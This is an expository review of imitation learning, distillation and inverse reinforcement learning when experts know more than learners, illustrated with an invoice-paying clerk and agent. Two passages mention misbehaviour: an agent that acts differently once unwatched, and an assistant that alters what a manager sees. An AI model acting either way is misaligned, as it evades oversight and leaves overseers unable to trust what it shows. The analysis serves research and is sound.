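When nobody has checked the answers, developers can test whether a teacher's repeated answers agree. In *GATES* (2026), by Stein, Huang and Goldstein, the teacher sees a document that the student doesn't. It answers each question eight times, and training uses the question only if at least four answers agree. The method keeps the reasoning that led to the agreed answer, except where it openly mentions the document. The student's accuracy on new questions rose from 46% to 62% with the agreement test and to 54% without it. That eight-point gap is only four questions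 out of 50, but the test also helped on public maths benchmarks, where the average was 35.4% with it and 31.1% without.

Stein and colleagues suggest that the test removes reasoning that works only with the document at hand. A teacher can recover from a bad step by rereading the document, but the student can't. But teachers can also agree on an answer that the student couldn't have reached. If eight teachers all know that the manager refused an invoice, they will all choose Hold, and the example will pass.

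### When the hidden information is about a person

In an office, the hidden information is often what somebody wants. *Mind2Dialogue* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026; not the AgentNet team) simulates users whose goals, moods and worries change during a conversation. Before each message, the simulator updates a written record of the user's state. A language model writes the user's message from that record, and another model, the "Oracle" assistant, replies using the same record. The student trains on the Oracle's replies but gets only the conversation as input.

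The best student again gives the average of the Oracle's responses, this time over all the states of mind that fit the conversation. It can learn to infer the user's goals from any clues in their wording, but it has to treat two users with different goals alike if they write exactly the same thing.

The training data also included questions and answers about the simulated users. The three student models gained between 26.6 and 40.9 percentage points on a test of writing responses that follow a user's preferences. Most of the gain came from the conversations, at least for Llama, one of the three. Its score rose from 24.5% to 66.0% after training on conversations alone but fell to 22.7% after training only on the questions and answers. These comparisons don't show how much the Oracle's access to the hidden record helped, because the conversations could also have taught the student a better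 general style.

Models whose responses improved did not always get better at predicting what people believe or do. On a test of predicting what someone in a story believes, Qwen gained 13.0 points and Llama 24.8, but OLMo lost 8.2. OLMo also lost 7.0 points on predicting what the person would do next, even though it gained 26.6 points on following preferences. A developer who measured only response quality would have missed the decline.

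### People who already know

Much of this should also apply to recordings of people. A clerk who has just spoken to a manager is like the model that has seen the solution. She has nothing to check, so her recording is short and correct and shows no hesitation. An agent trained on hundreds of recordings like it would rarely see anyone check whether to pay. If a language model later writes reasons for her clicks, they will probably sound confident too.

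Recordings are also more like the 800 fine-tuning responses than on-policy teaching, since the clerk isn't there to comment on the agent's own attempts. Fine-tuning on those responses reduced the AIME24 score by 63%, compared with about 40% for on-policy teaching with the full solution. The two kinds of training differed in other ways, so the size of the gap is only a rough guide. None of these experiments used recordings of people working on computers.

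The value of doubt may be different in office tasks than in maths problems. A student model that writes "wait" while solving a maths problem can recheck its work and perhaps find the answer. But an agent's doubt about an invoice is useful only if the agent then asks the manager or leaves the invoice unpaid.

Office work can also be as repetitive as the chemistry questions. When it is, confident demonstrations probably do little harm if the screen shows everything the decision depends on. The clerk's decisions about invoices, however, depend on information the screen doesn't show.

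The hardest difference to overcome is that a language model's developers know exactly what extra information they gave the teacher. They can run the same model without that information, compare the two, and subtract some of its influence. Nobody can do this with an experienced clerk, because nobody has listed her years of memories and there is no copy of her without them.

A new employee may be the closest substitute. Someone in their first week has to look up the supplier, search for the rule and phone the manager, so their recording would show steps that the experienced clerk skips. New employees also make more mistakes and know the software less well, so not every difference between the two recordings would come from hidden knowledge. But a company could ask the clerk about the points where only the newcomer stopped to find something out.

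## Correcting the agent while it works

A company that asks its clerk about old recordings depends on her memory. It could instead have her sit beside the agent and correct it while each invoice is still open. Her corrections would cover the agent's mistakes, which her recordings don't contain because she never made them.

### Labelling the situations the agent reaches

The standard method is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). It works as follows:

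1. The expert performs the task, and the developer trains a first policy on the recordings.
2. That policy attempts the task. In early rounds, the expert may make some of the choices so that the policy doesn't spend the whole run stuck in one place.
3. For every situation the run reached, the expert gives the action they would have taken.
4. The developer adds these answers to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on everything.
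5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the developer keeps the policy that performs best in validation.

Suppose the agent opens the wrong supplier's page. The clerk never makes this mistake, so her recordings don't show how to get back. After one round of DAgger, the training data includes that page and the action she says to take there.

The two methods come with different guarantees. Let $J$ be a policy's total cost over a task of $T$ steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1, and let $\pi^*$ be the expert's policy. If a clone takes the wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations the expert reached, then

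$$J(\pi_{BC}) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

After enough rounds, DAgger finds a policy for which

$$J(\pi_{DAgger}) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

Here $\epsilon_N$ is the error of the best single policy on the situations from all $N$ rounds, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. The last term doesn't grow with the length of the task.

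For a task of 40 steps and an error of 1%, the first bound allows an extra cost of 16. The second allows 0.4 plus the constant if $u$ is 1. The clone's bound is worse because one early mistake can leave the clone in unfamiliar situations for the rest of the task, and on some problems clones do perform that badly. When nobody can repair a mistake, $u$ grows with $T$, as $H$ does in Swamy and colleagues' bound, and DAgger loses its advantage.

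Ross and colleagues tested both methods on a racing game whose track floats in space, training a linear controller on a person's steering. The clone kept falling off no matter how many laps it trained on, because the person's laps were all alike and showed few recoveries. DAgger added one lap of training data per round, and after 15 rounds the kart never fell. At about 1,000 labelled images per lap and five images per second, the 15 rounds took roughly 50 minutes of human steering.

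In the second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future exactly. The learner had only features of the picture and its own recent actions. A learner trained only on the expert's demonstrations often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. With DAgger, the learner got past them and covered about 3,000 of the roughly 4,250 units in an average stage. The shortfall may have come partly from the expert's extra knowledge and partly from the learner's simplicity, but the experiment doesn't separate the two.

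### What a takeover tells the learner

Labelling thousands of situations while someone else is in control is tedious. It is less tiring for a person to watch the agent and take control only when it goes wrong. The agent then trains on the person's actions while in control. Guo and colleagues trained a robot this way.

The timing of a takeover is also informative, but easy to misread. If the clerk notices three clicks late that the agent chose the wrong supplier, her takeover shows the agent how to recover but not which click was the mistake. A developer who treats everything before the takeover as approved will train the agent to repeat the error.

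The absence of a takeover is evidence only if the person watching knows enough to object. Suppose the agent pays every invoice, managers approve 80% of them, and the clerk stops a share $m$ of the unapproved payments but never stops an approved one. If she lets a payment through, the probability that a manager approved it is

$$P(\text{approved} \mid \text{no takeover}) = \frac{0.8}{0.8 + 0.2(1-m)}$$

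This is 97.6% if she catches nine in ten unapproved payments and 88.9% if she catches half. If a colleague who missed the phone calls watches instead, $m$ is zero and the figure stays at 80%.

An agent could also come to depend on being watched. It might learn to move the cursor to Pay, wait a moment, and click if nobody stops it. This would work well while the clerk was watching, but once she left, the agent would pay every invoice she would have refused.

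Takeovers also give a distorted sample of decisions. If the clerk steps in only to stop payments, her takeovers in 1,000 invoices consist of 200 Holds and no Pays. An agent trained only on those would hold everything. If the developer adds the 800 payments she let through, the data again contains 80% Pay and 20% Hold, and the agent goes back to behaving as it did before the corrections.

### The same screen with two corrections

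DAgger has the same problem, because the clerk's labels differ on screens that look identical.

The error guarantee still holds, but it isn't much use here. If an invoice takes 40 steps and the agent's only mistake is getting the Pay decision wrong one time in five, its average error is 0.5% per step. With $u = 1$, the term $uT\epsilon_N$ comes to $40 \times 0.005 = 0.2$ mistakes per invoice, or 200 per 1,000 invoices. More rounds of correction can't reduce this, because $\epsilon_N$ is already the error of the best policy available.

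Correction is more useful when the context shows up later, such as when a bank returns a payment. Swamy and colleagues' theorem favours on-policy learning in this case. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), a study of learners that see less than their experts, also found that imitation worked better when the expert labelled the learner's own runs.

### Experts who know too much to imitate

An expert's example can be dangerous to copy when the expert knows more than the learner. Warrington, Lavington and colleagues (2020) show this in *Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs* with a frozen lake that has one patch of weak ice. The expert can see the patch, so it walks across the lake and steps around the weak ice. The learner can't see the patch, so it should walk around the whole lake. The expert never demonstrates that route, so a learner that imitates it walks straight across and often falls in.

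In the second task, Tiger Door, the learner doesn't know which of two places is safe. It can find out by making a short detour to press a button. The expert already knows, so it never presses the button, and the learner never learns to press it.

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, use a row of doors. The first needs a code, which the learner can discover by trial and error, and pays 1. One of the others pays 2 and the rest cost 2, and only the expert knows which is which. The expert always opens the door that pays 2, so an imitator learns to choose at random among the doors without a code. These are the average rewards:

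| Task | Expert | Learner that imitates the expert | Best policy without the hidden fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 10.66 | −26.6 | 4 |
| Tiger Door | 6 | −54 | 2 |
| Poisoned Doors | 2 | −0.59 | 1 |

The Tiger Door figures show how much a learner can gain by getting information. The learner loses 2 points for each move and 100 for a wrong guess, so it would average −54 if it guessed right half the time. Pressing the button would raise its average by 56 points, leaving it only 4 points below the expert.

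An uninformed learner can also waste time when there is no danger. In another of Weihs and colleagues' examples, the goal is at one end of a corridor and the learner can see only a short distance. The expert goes left half the time and right half the time, so the learner chooses left or right at random at every step. If an end comes into view only after ten steps in either direction, the learner takes 100 steps on average to see one, whereas sticking to one direction would take ten.

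They tested a two-dimensional version with teachers that could see different distances. Students did almost as well as possible when the teacher saw exactly as far as they did, and much worse when it saw even slightly further. The largest differences in viewing distance weren't always the most harmful, though.

*Impossibly Good Experts and How to Follow Them* (Walsman, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls such experts "impossibly good" because no learner without their information can match them. The clerk, for example, makes no mistakes with invoices because she knows what the managers said. A developer who picks the most successful demonstrator may therefore pick someone whose example is hard to use.

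### Changing the expert or the use of its advice

Warrington and colleagues' solution is to retrain the expert. Their algorithm, A2D, repeatedly runs the learner, uses reinforcement learning to change the expert so that a learner imitating it would get more reward, and then trains the learner to imitate the changed expert. On the frozen lake, the expert eventually walks around the lake even though it can see the weak ice. In both of their toy tasks, A2D found the best policy available to the learner.

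They also tested A2D in a driving simulator, where a child runs out from behind a parked truck in half of the trials. The original expert knows whether the child is there and slows down only when there is one. A learner with a front camera can't tell until the child appears, when it may be too late to stop. With A2D, the learner avoided the collisions and earned a higher reward than with ordinary imitation, though it learned more slowly.

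Weihs and colleagues leave the expert alone and change how much the learner listens to it. Their method, ADVISOR, trains a second copy of the learner only to imitate. If this copy can predict the expert's action, the main learner imitates too. If it can't, the main learner relies more on reward. For situation $s$, the loss is

$$w(s)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}} + (1-w(s))\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}}, \qquad w(s) = e^{-\alpha d(s)}$$

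where $d(s)$ measures how far the copy's prediction is from the expert's action, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the weight on imitation falls.

ADVISOR earned the full reward of 1 in Poisoned Doors, whereas reinforcement learning alone earned 0. In a simulated home, it reached a given position 88.2% of the time, compared with 79.0% for reinforcement learning and 76.7% for imitation. But when the task was to find a type of object, it succeeded slightly less often than reinforcement learning alone, 29.9% of the time compared with 31.6%.

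The clerk's invoices show a weakness in this weighting. The copy predicts Pay with 80% probability, so if $\alpha = 1$ and $d$ is the KL divergence, the imitation weight is 0.8 when the clerk pays and 0.2 when she holds. The method therefore gives the least weight to the labels that show she knew something missing from the recording. The imitation term alone would raise the agent's probability of Pay from 80% to 94%, and the reward would have to bring it back down. Weihs and colleagues discuss alternative measures that could avoid this by comparing all the situations that look the same to the learner.

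The second copy might be useful to a company even without the rest of the method. If a clone trained on plenty of recordings still can't predict a decision, hidden context is one likely reason. Another is that people sometimes choose freely between equivalent actions, such as using a menu or a keyboard shortcut. Someone would have to ask the clerk which reason applied.

Training can also use privileged information to judge actions instead of demonstrating them. *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (2017) trained robots to act from camera images, while a separate network with access to the full state scored their actions. A DAgger learner that copied a full-state expert improved faster at first than these robots did, but levelled off at a lower score. In the clerk's case, the managers' decisions would be used to grade the agent's choices. The agent could then learn that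 asking helps, provided it was able to ask.

All of these methods need a reward, and A2D also needs an expert that the developer can retrain. Walsman and colleagues give criteria for when imitation alone is enough, and their method, ELF Distillation, uses rewards when those criteria aren't met.

With a human expert, it may be easier to withhold the information in the first place. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) hid part of the task from people demonstrating robotic peg insertion and a video game. The demonstrators had to explore, and policies trained to imitate them did better on new tasks than policies trained to imitate fully informed demonstrators. In their analysis, the error on new tasks scales with $\sqrt{I/m}$, where $I$ is how much the demonstrator knows about the task and $m$ is the number of tasks demonstrated. Halving what the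 demonstrator knows should therefore help about as much as doubling the number of tasks.

A company could do this by giving the clerk invoices for which someone else had taken the phone calls. Like a new employee, she would have to find out what the managers had decided, but she would already know the software.

### Computer-use agents that learn from their own mistakes

Some recent computer-use agents train on situations they reached themselves, but with software instead of a human correcting them. *Skill-Guided Continuation Distillation for GUI Agents* (2026) describes one such method, SGCD. Its developers found that failures usually began early in a task and followed a few patterns, such as stopping too soon or repeating an action that didn't work.

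SGCD first runs the agent several times on each training task. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then analyzes the successes and failures and writes a "skill" that lists a plan, the important screen elements, the traps to avoid and the signs of success. Next, the agent attempts the task again without the skill for between 1 and 20 steps. The same model then receives the skill and tries to finish the task from there. A program checks the final state, and a language model rejects accidental successes and unsafe actions. The agent trains on the successful continuations, along with complete runs by stronger models and its own successful runs. It does not receive the skill when it is deployed.

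These are the results on OSWorld-Verified:

| Starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.7% | 55.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| STEP3-VL-10B | 24.1% | 53.2% |

The gains don't all come from correction, since the training also included runs by stronger models. A more specific test used 142 tasks that the original agent had failed. The original agent took the first few steps, and another model then tried to finish the task without a skill. The original 8-billion-parameter model finished 18.9% of these tasks, and the trained one finished 39.2%. For the 30-billion-parameter model, the rate rose from 18.8% to 50.3% after training.

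The developers also tested which parts of the method mattered in its first round. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 45.7% with full skills and 39.9% without any. Switching at every point from step 1 to step 20 worked better than any narrower range. Training on the second half of each run worked better than training on all of it, which supports leaving out the actions before a human takeover.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) report higher scores in *CUA-Master* for a 27-billion-parameter agent: 80.2 on OSWorld-Verified and 36.9 on OSWorld 2.0. When an attempt goes wrong during data collection, their system keeps the part that worked, returns to a saved snapshot and tries again with feedback. SGCD has to run each task from the beginning, which its developers list as a major expense.

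Software, not a person, corrects the agent in SGCD, and Yu and colleagues argue that human recordings are good training material but too expensive to collect at scale. Software can correct the agent in these projects because a program can check whether the task succeeded. If an invoice needs a manager's approval, a program can't check whether the agent handled it correctly unless someone gives the program the manager's decision.

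Even then, as with the information given to teacher models, the skill would have to be a rule that applies to every invoice, such as getting the manager's decision before paying.

### Asking a better-informed partner

An agent that asks a question can be corrected before it makes a mistake. In *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested this with a tabletop game. Two language-model agents had to put objects into the right bins, but each knew only some of the rules, such as "these two objects go in the same bin". Placing an object, asking a question and sharing a rule each took one move.

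Asking generally worked better than volunteering information. With Llama 3.1 8B reasoning before each move, pairs that could only ask won 56.7% of games, pairs that could only volunteer won 37.0%, and pairs that could do both won 58.7%. When agents could only volunteer information, 79% of what they shared was redundant. Pairs that could do both also wasted some questions. About 15% of their questions were about an object whose location the agent already knew, and 13% went unanswered.

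However, the agents that couldn't communicate at all had the highest success rate. Without written reasoning, the same Llama model won 84.7% of games by trial and error. This worked well because the game rejected many wrong placements, and the agent could then try another bin.

Thirty people then played 360 games with versions of the agent that also had software to filter out invalid moves:

| What the agent could do | Games won | Average moves |
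|---|---|---|
| Ask and volunteer | 92.2% | 18.99 |
| Ask only | 87.8% | 19.10 |
| Volunteer only | 77.8% | 22.07 |
| Neither | 91.1% | 18.76 |

The silent agent was about as successful and as fast as the one that could ask questions and volunteer information, but it had 3.64 rejected placements per game instead of 1.92. The communicating agent used about 1.9 moves per game to ask or share, and each replaced roughly one rejected placement, so communicating added almost no moves overall. Players also found the silent agent more confusing, and they kept trying to talk to it although it never replied.

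In *Emergence*, Baek, Liu and Ukpong (2025) had a leader agent that knew where everything was in a simulated home guide a follower agent that could see only two metres. In one failure, the leader told the follower, which was facing a wall, to move forward, and the follower obeyed. The leader saw the target in 35% of 100 episodes, but the pair reached it in only 17%. A single agent with normal sight reached it in 16%.

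The follower asked an average of 2.00 questions in successful episodes and 0.99 in failed ones, while the number of instructions hardly differed. Baek and colleagues conclude that the questions drove success. That is plausible, but the averages can't establish it. There were only 17 successes, and the published results don't include a separate score for pairs in which the follower couldn't ask questions. In some episodes, it may also have been easier both to ask a useful question and to find the target.

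### Three ways to correct the clerk's agent

Suppose the clerk's company tries three policies, each on 1,000 invoices of which managers approve 800.

Under the first policy, the clerk corrects individual payments. While she watches, she stops all 200 unapproved payments, so the office runs well. But the agent sees only 200 Holds on screens that look like the other 800, so it pays all 1,000 once she leaves.

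Under the second, she gives a reason with each correction. Suppose the reason for 120 of the refused invoices is that the amount is higher than on the purchase order. The order is on file two menus away, but she never opens it because the manager has already compared the figures. The agent learns from her reason where to look, so it can hold those 120 invoices by itself. For the other 80, her reason is only that the manager refused. The agent knows the rule for these but can't apply it, so it still pays them.

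Under the third policy, the clerk gives the action that someone who sees only the screen should take, rather than the action she would take herself. For every invoice, that action is to ask the manager. Her labels no longer differ between identical screens, so the agent can learn them perfectly. The manager's reply then becomes part of the agent's history, so the choice between Pay and Hold depends on something the agent can see. A2D makes the same change to its expert, and the clerk can make it by following an instruction.

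The company can also combine the second and third policies, holding the 120 invoices that exceed their purchase orders and asking about the rest:

| Policy | Unapproved invoices paid after training | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| Correct each payment | 200 | 0 |
| Correct and give a reason | 80 | 0 |
| Ask before paying | 0 | 1,000 |
| Give reasons and ask | 0 | 880 |

Whether the questions are worthwhile depends on their cost. Suppose an unapproved payment costs \$500, a needless delay to an approved invoice costs \$10, and a question takes \$3 of the manager's time. Paying every invoice would cost \$100,000, holding every invoice \$8,000, asking about every invoice \$3,000, and the combined policy \$2,640. If a question cost more than \$8, holding every invoice would be cheaper than asking about every invoice.

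The managers in this office already phone the clerk with their decisions, so the agent's questions would mostly replace those calls. A manager could answer several questions at once from a list.

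## Inferring a reward when the demonstrator knew more

Whether the clerk's agent should ask before paying depends on what a wrong payment costs. A company may have no figure for this, but an experienced clerk behaves as if she has a rough idea of it. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover such values by inferring a reward function from someone's actions, assuming that those actions tended to score well under it.

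An inferred reward could be more useful than a clone. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, Choi and Kim (2011) point out that a reward function is easier to transfer to a similar problem than a policy. If the company bought new accounting software, a clone of the clerk would fail, but an agent that had inferred her reward function could work out what to click.

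Because people make mistakes, many methods assume that the demonstrator is only noisily rational. If $r(a,c)$ is the reward for action $a$ in context $c$, the demonstrator chooses $a$ with probability

$$P(a \mid c) = \frac{\exp(r(a,c))}{\sum_{a'}\exp(r(a',c))}$$

Boltzmann rationality assumes that a demonstrator is more likely to choose better actions, and that the more reward a mistake would lose, the rarer it is. In tasks with several steps, the model uses an action's long-run value instead of its immediate reward.

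### What the clerk's payments reveal

Suppose holding an invoice is worth 0 points, paying an approved one is worth +2 and paying a refused one is worth −2. The clerk still knows which 80% of invoices the managers approved, but she now makes mistakes at the rate the formula gives, so she pays 88% of approved invoices and 12% of refused ones. Out of 1,000 invoices, she pays about 705 approved ones and 24 refused ones, which together are 73% of all the invoices.

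A learner without access to the managers' decisions has to fit all 1,000 choices with a single value for paying. The value that produces a 73% payment rate is $\ln(0.728/0.272) \approx 0.99$. The learner infers that paying is always worth about 1 point more than holding. An agent that maximises this reward pays every invoice and earns 1.2 points per invoice on average, not far below the clerk's 1.36.

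Now suppose that paying a refused invoice is worth −20. The clerk stops making that mistake almost entirely, but she was rarely making it before, so her overall payment rate hardly changes:

| Value of paying a refused invoice | Refused invoices the clerk pays (of 200) | All invoices she pays (of 1,000) | Inferred value of paying | True average value of paying everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 24 | 728 | +0.99 | +1.2 |
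| −5 | 1 | 706 | +0.88 | +0.6 |
| −20 | 0 | 705 | +0.87 | −2.4 |
| −200 | 0 | 705 | +0.87 | −38.4 |

At −20, the learner still infers that paying is worth +0.87, although paying every invoice is now worse than doing nothing. An agent that maximises the inferred reward pays them all and loses 2.4 points per invoice, while a clone that paid 70.5% of invoices at random would lose about 1.7.

The penalty for a mistake affects the recordings only through how often the clerk makes that mistake. Once she avoids it nearly every time, a larger penalty barely changes the recordings. Even the difference between −2 and −20 is hard to detect, since it changes the payment rate by 2.4 percentage points and chance typically changes it by about 1.4 points in a sample of 1,000.

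Recording the managers' decisions would solve most of the problem. The learner could then infer that paying refused invoices is bad, because the clerk almost never does it. It still couldn't measure how bad, because even with a penalty of 20 points, the clerk would mistakenly pay only about one in 485 million refused invoices. That doesn't affect the right action, which is to hold a refused invoice whether the penalty is 20 points or 200.

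Real mistakes don't follow the formula neatly either. If the clerk misclicks on one refused invoice in 100, however much is at stake, the formula implies that a misclick is only 4.6 points worse than the correct click.

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the same failure in highway driving. When the recordings leave out how hard the car in front is braking, inverse reinforcement learning may not produce a policy that drives as well as the person did.

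### Different rewards behind the same behaviour

Some ambiguity remains even when the learner sees everything the demonstrator saw. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly how much in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They showed that a Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward function except for two kinds of change, assuming unlimited data, a known environment and a demonstrator whose behaviour matches the learner's model.

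One is potential shaping, which adds points on reaching a state and takes them back on leaving it. If $\Phi(s)$ is an arbitrary number for each state and $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards, the new reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ with action $a$ is

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

A reward function might give the clerk 5 points for opening an invoice and take 5 away when she finishes with it, whether she presses Pay or Hold. Those points wouldn't change which button she chooses, so we can't tell from her behaviour whether they exist.

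The other change moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose the bank accepts 90% of payments immediately and queries the rest. If paying is worth 2 points on average, each result might be worth 2, or an accepted payment might be worth 3 and a queried one −7, since $0.9 \times 3 - 0.1 \times 7 = 2$. The clerk would behave the same way in both cases.

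A demonstrator who never makes mistakes reveals even less. Her behaviour fits any reward function that makes the same actions best, so a flawless clerk's actions don't show whether a wrong payment loses 2 points or 200. An occasional mistake is informative because, under the formula, its frequency depends on how many points it loses.

Skalse and colleagues stress that ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result. Let $f(R)$ be the data that a reward function would produce and $g(R)$ what the developer wants to compute from it, such as the best policy. The data is sufficient if

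$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \implies g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

Both kinds of change pass this test if the agent works in the environment where the clerk was recorded, but they can fail it elsewhere. If the company moves to a bank that queries half of all payments, paying is still worth 2 points under the first set of values but −2 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the new environment's dynamics differ from the old one's, the data may not limit the expected reward that the learned function gives an action. They suggest combining data from several environments to reduce the ambiguity.

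Their theorems assume the learner can see the state. When approvals are hidden, the test can fail even if the bank stays the same. A payment rate of 70.5% is consistent with a world where every payment is worth +0.87 and with one where a fifth of payments lose 20 points each. Paying everything is the best policy in the first world but loses heavily in the second.

### What someone pays to avoid a mistake

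What the clerk gives up to avoid a mistake is a better clue to how bad the mistake is. Suppose she has to phone the manager herself, each call takes $k$ points off her reward, and paying a refused invoice takes off $L$. If she calls about every invoice and pays the approved ones, she earns $0.8 \times 2 - k$ on average. If she pays everything without calling, she earns $0.8 \times 2 - 0.2L$. So if a rational clerk makes the calls, we can infer that $L$ is more than $5k$. If she also calls about a supplier whose invoices managers refuse only once in 100, we can infer that $L$ is more than $100k$.

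This works only if the recordings show the calls. It also fails if the managers phone her, as they did in the original example, because she then gets the information without giving anything up.

Choi and Kim study demonstrators who have to gather information before acting. In their Tiger problem, an expert chooses between two doors, one hiding a reward of 10 and the other a tiger that carries a penalty of 100. The expert can listen for the tiger as often as they like, with a penalty of 1 each time, and the sound indicates the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. After one sound, opening the other door has an expected reward of $0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 100 = -6.5$. After two matching sounds, the expert is 97% sure, and the expected reward rises to about 6.7. The expert's choice to keep listening is therefore evidence of how large the tiger's penalty is.

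The Tiger problem also shows why comparing reward functions number by number can mislead. Reducing the reward behind the good door from 10 to 5.68 leaves the best policy unchanged. Changing the reward for listening from −1 to +3.05 is a slightly smaller change, but it produces a different best policy, which earns 1.02 under the true rewards instead of 1.93.

When Choi and Kim gave their algorithm the expert's complete policy, it found rewards that led to behaviour as good as the expert's on four of five test problems. On the fifth, in which a rover collects rocks, the new policy's true value differed from the expert's by 13.42 points, even though the two policies had equal value under the inferred reward.

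Choi and Kim's approach works only if the expert acts optimally and the developer knows how actions change the world and how observations arise from it. If the developer has recordings instead of the expert's complete policy, the recordings must include what the expert observed, so that the algorithm can reconstruct the expert's beliefs step by step. The clerk's recordings would need to include a log of her phone calls. Even then, a reward of zero for everything always fits, because it makes every policy optimal. Choi and Kim therefore prefer rewards that are mostly zero and make the expert's policy outperform the alternatives by a wide margin.

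The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) distinguishes the problem of an expert with a limited view from that of a learner who sees only part of the demonstration. The clerk's agent has the second problem. In *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (2023), Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues say that existing methods need an excessive amount of data when the learner has less information than the expert. They reduce this gap by giving the learner part of the task as a logical rule. In the clerk's case, someone in the office would have to write down the rule about getting the manager's approval.

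### Inferring knowledge and reward together

Without the phone log, a learner could treat the manager's decision as unknown and try to infer it along with the clerk's goal. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) does this for an observer watching someone who knows the true state of the world. The observer lists every combination of goal and starting state, then weights each one by how well it predicts the person's actions. For a single decision, with goal $g$, hidden context $c$ and action $a$, the rule is

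$$P(g, c \mid a) \propto P(g)\,P(c)\,P(a \mid c, g)$$

If the learner already knows the clerk's values, say +2 for an approved payment and −2 for a refused one, it can use the clerk's action to estimate how likely it is that the manager refused the invoice. A Hold raises that probability from 20% to 65%. The increase is limited because this clerk also holds 12% of approved invoices by mistake.

Inferring her values as well is much harder, because the result depends on what the learner assumes about the managers. Suppose it knows that an approved payment is worth +2 and wants to find the value of a refused one. The clerk pays 72.8% of invoices, and the true value is −2:

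| Share of invoices the learner assumes managers approve | Inferred value of paying a refused invoice |
|---|---|
| 78% | −1.5 |
| 80% (correct) | −2.0 |
| 82% | −3.3 |
| 83% | No value fits |

An error of two or three percentage points changes the answer substantially or leaves no answer. At 83%, the approved invoices alone would account for more payments than the clerk made. A developer would notice that, but the answers at 78% and 82% look reasonable.

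The demonstrator's beliefs can also be wrong. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) infers a user's mistaken beliefs about how an environment responds to their actions, which can keep inverse reinforcement learning from treating the resulting errors as preferences. The method worked in simulations and a small user study, but its belief models had at most seven parameters in continuous tasks. Modeling an office worker's beliefs about colleagues, suppliers and software would take far more parameters.

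### Measuring how much is missing

A more modest aim is to find out whether the recordings omit something important. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) starts with a medical example much like the clerk's. Doctors give Treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and Treatment B to the rest, but the dataset doesn't include blood pressure. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning may infer that B is better and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes. It is equally possible that every decision was right and the data is incomplete.

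Benac and colleagues choose the second explanation by assuming the doctors are experts. Their method first learns a shared reward function from the recorded information. It then freezes that function and finds, for each patient or episode, the smallest adjustment to the reward that makes the recorded actions look close to optimal. The average size of these adjustments indicates how much information may be missing.

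They tested it on simulated navigation tasks where a hidden fact determined whether the expert turned left or right. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning matched almost all of the expert's actions away from the turns, but only 59% to 68% near them. The adjustments averaged 1.2 and 1.1 in two tasks with one hidden fact, and 2.7 in a task with two hidden facts. The adjustments were concentrated near the turns, so they showed where the missing information mattered.

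They then used real intensive-care records of treatments for low blood pressure. With all the recorded features, the average adjustment was 5.63. With time as the only feature, it was 13.66, and adding features that carried little information about treatment reduced it only to 13.56. The adjustment therefore reflected how much relevant information the features contained, not how many features there were.

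The adjustments also raised the share of matched actions in these records from 63% to 89%. But the method fits each patient's adjustment to that patient's own treatments, so the increase doesn't mean the method could predict treatment for a new patient.

A company could use large adjustments, like a clone's persistent errors, to choose which decisions to ask its clerk about. But the method can't recover what the clerk knew or what a wrong payment would have cost. It also attributes her mistakes to missing information. The noisy clerk holds about 272 invoices in 1,000, including roughly 95 approved ones she should have paid. Benac and colleagues say that their way of representing the adjustments may be hard to use when each state has many features, as a screenshot does.

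### Assistance games

An agent can act before it settles on one reward function. In an assistance game, a person and an AI assistant share a reward function, but only the person knows it, so the assistant has to learn it while helping. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) explains that the best strategies in such games lead the person to teach and the assistant to learn, and cites earlier work in which trained networks learned to ask questions.

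For the clerk's agent, suppose a question to the manager costs 0.5 points and the agent considers a loss of 2 or 20 for a wrong payment equally likely. These are its expected rewards:

| Action | If a wrong payment costs 2 | If it costs 20 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay without asking | 1.2 | −2.4 | −0.6 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, then pay if approved | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Asking is best, even though the agent hasn't learned the cost of a wrong payment. If it were certain that the cost was 2, it would pay without asking. An agent that had inferred a flat reward of +0.87 would also pay without asking, because its model has no hidden fact for the manager to reveal. An agent that is uncertain about the reward will ask only if its model allows for the manager knowing something that matters.

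Assistance games also don't guarantee that the assistant will be open with people. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* shows that even an assistant with exactly the right goal may have reason to interfere with what a person sees. For example, an agent that knows an invoice is a duplicate, but can communicate only through the list it gives the manager, might remove the invoice from the list. This could help her, but she might not be able to tell this agent from one that was hiding something.

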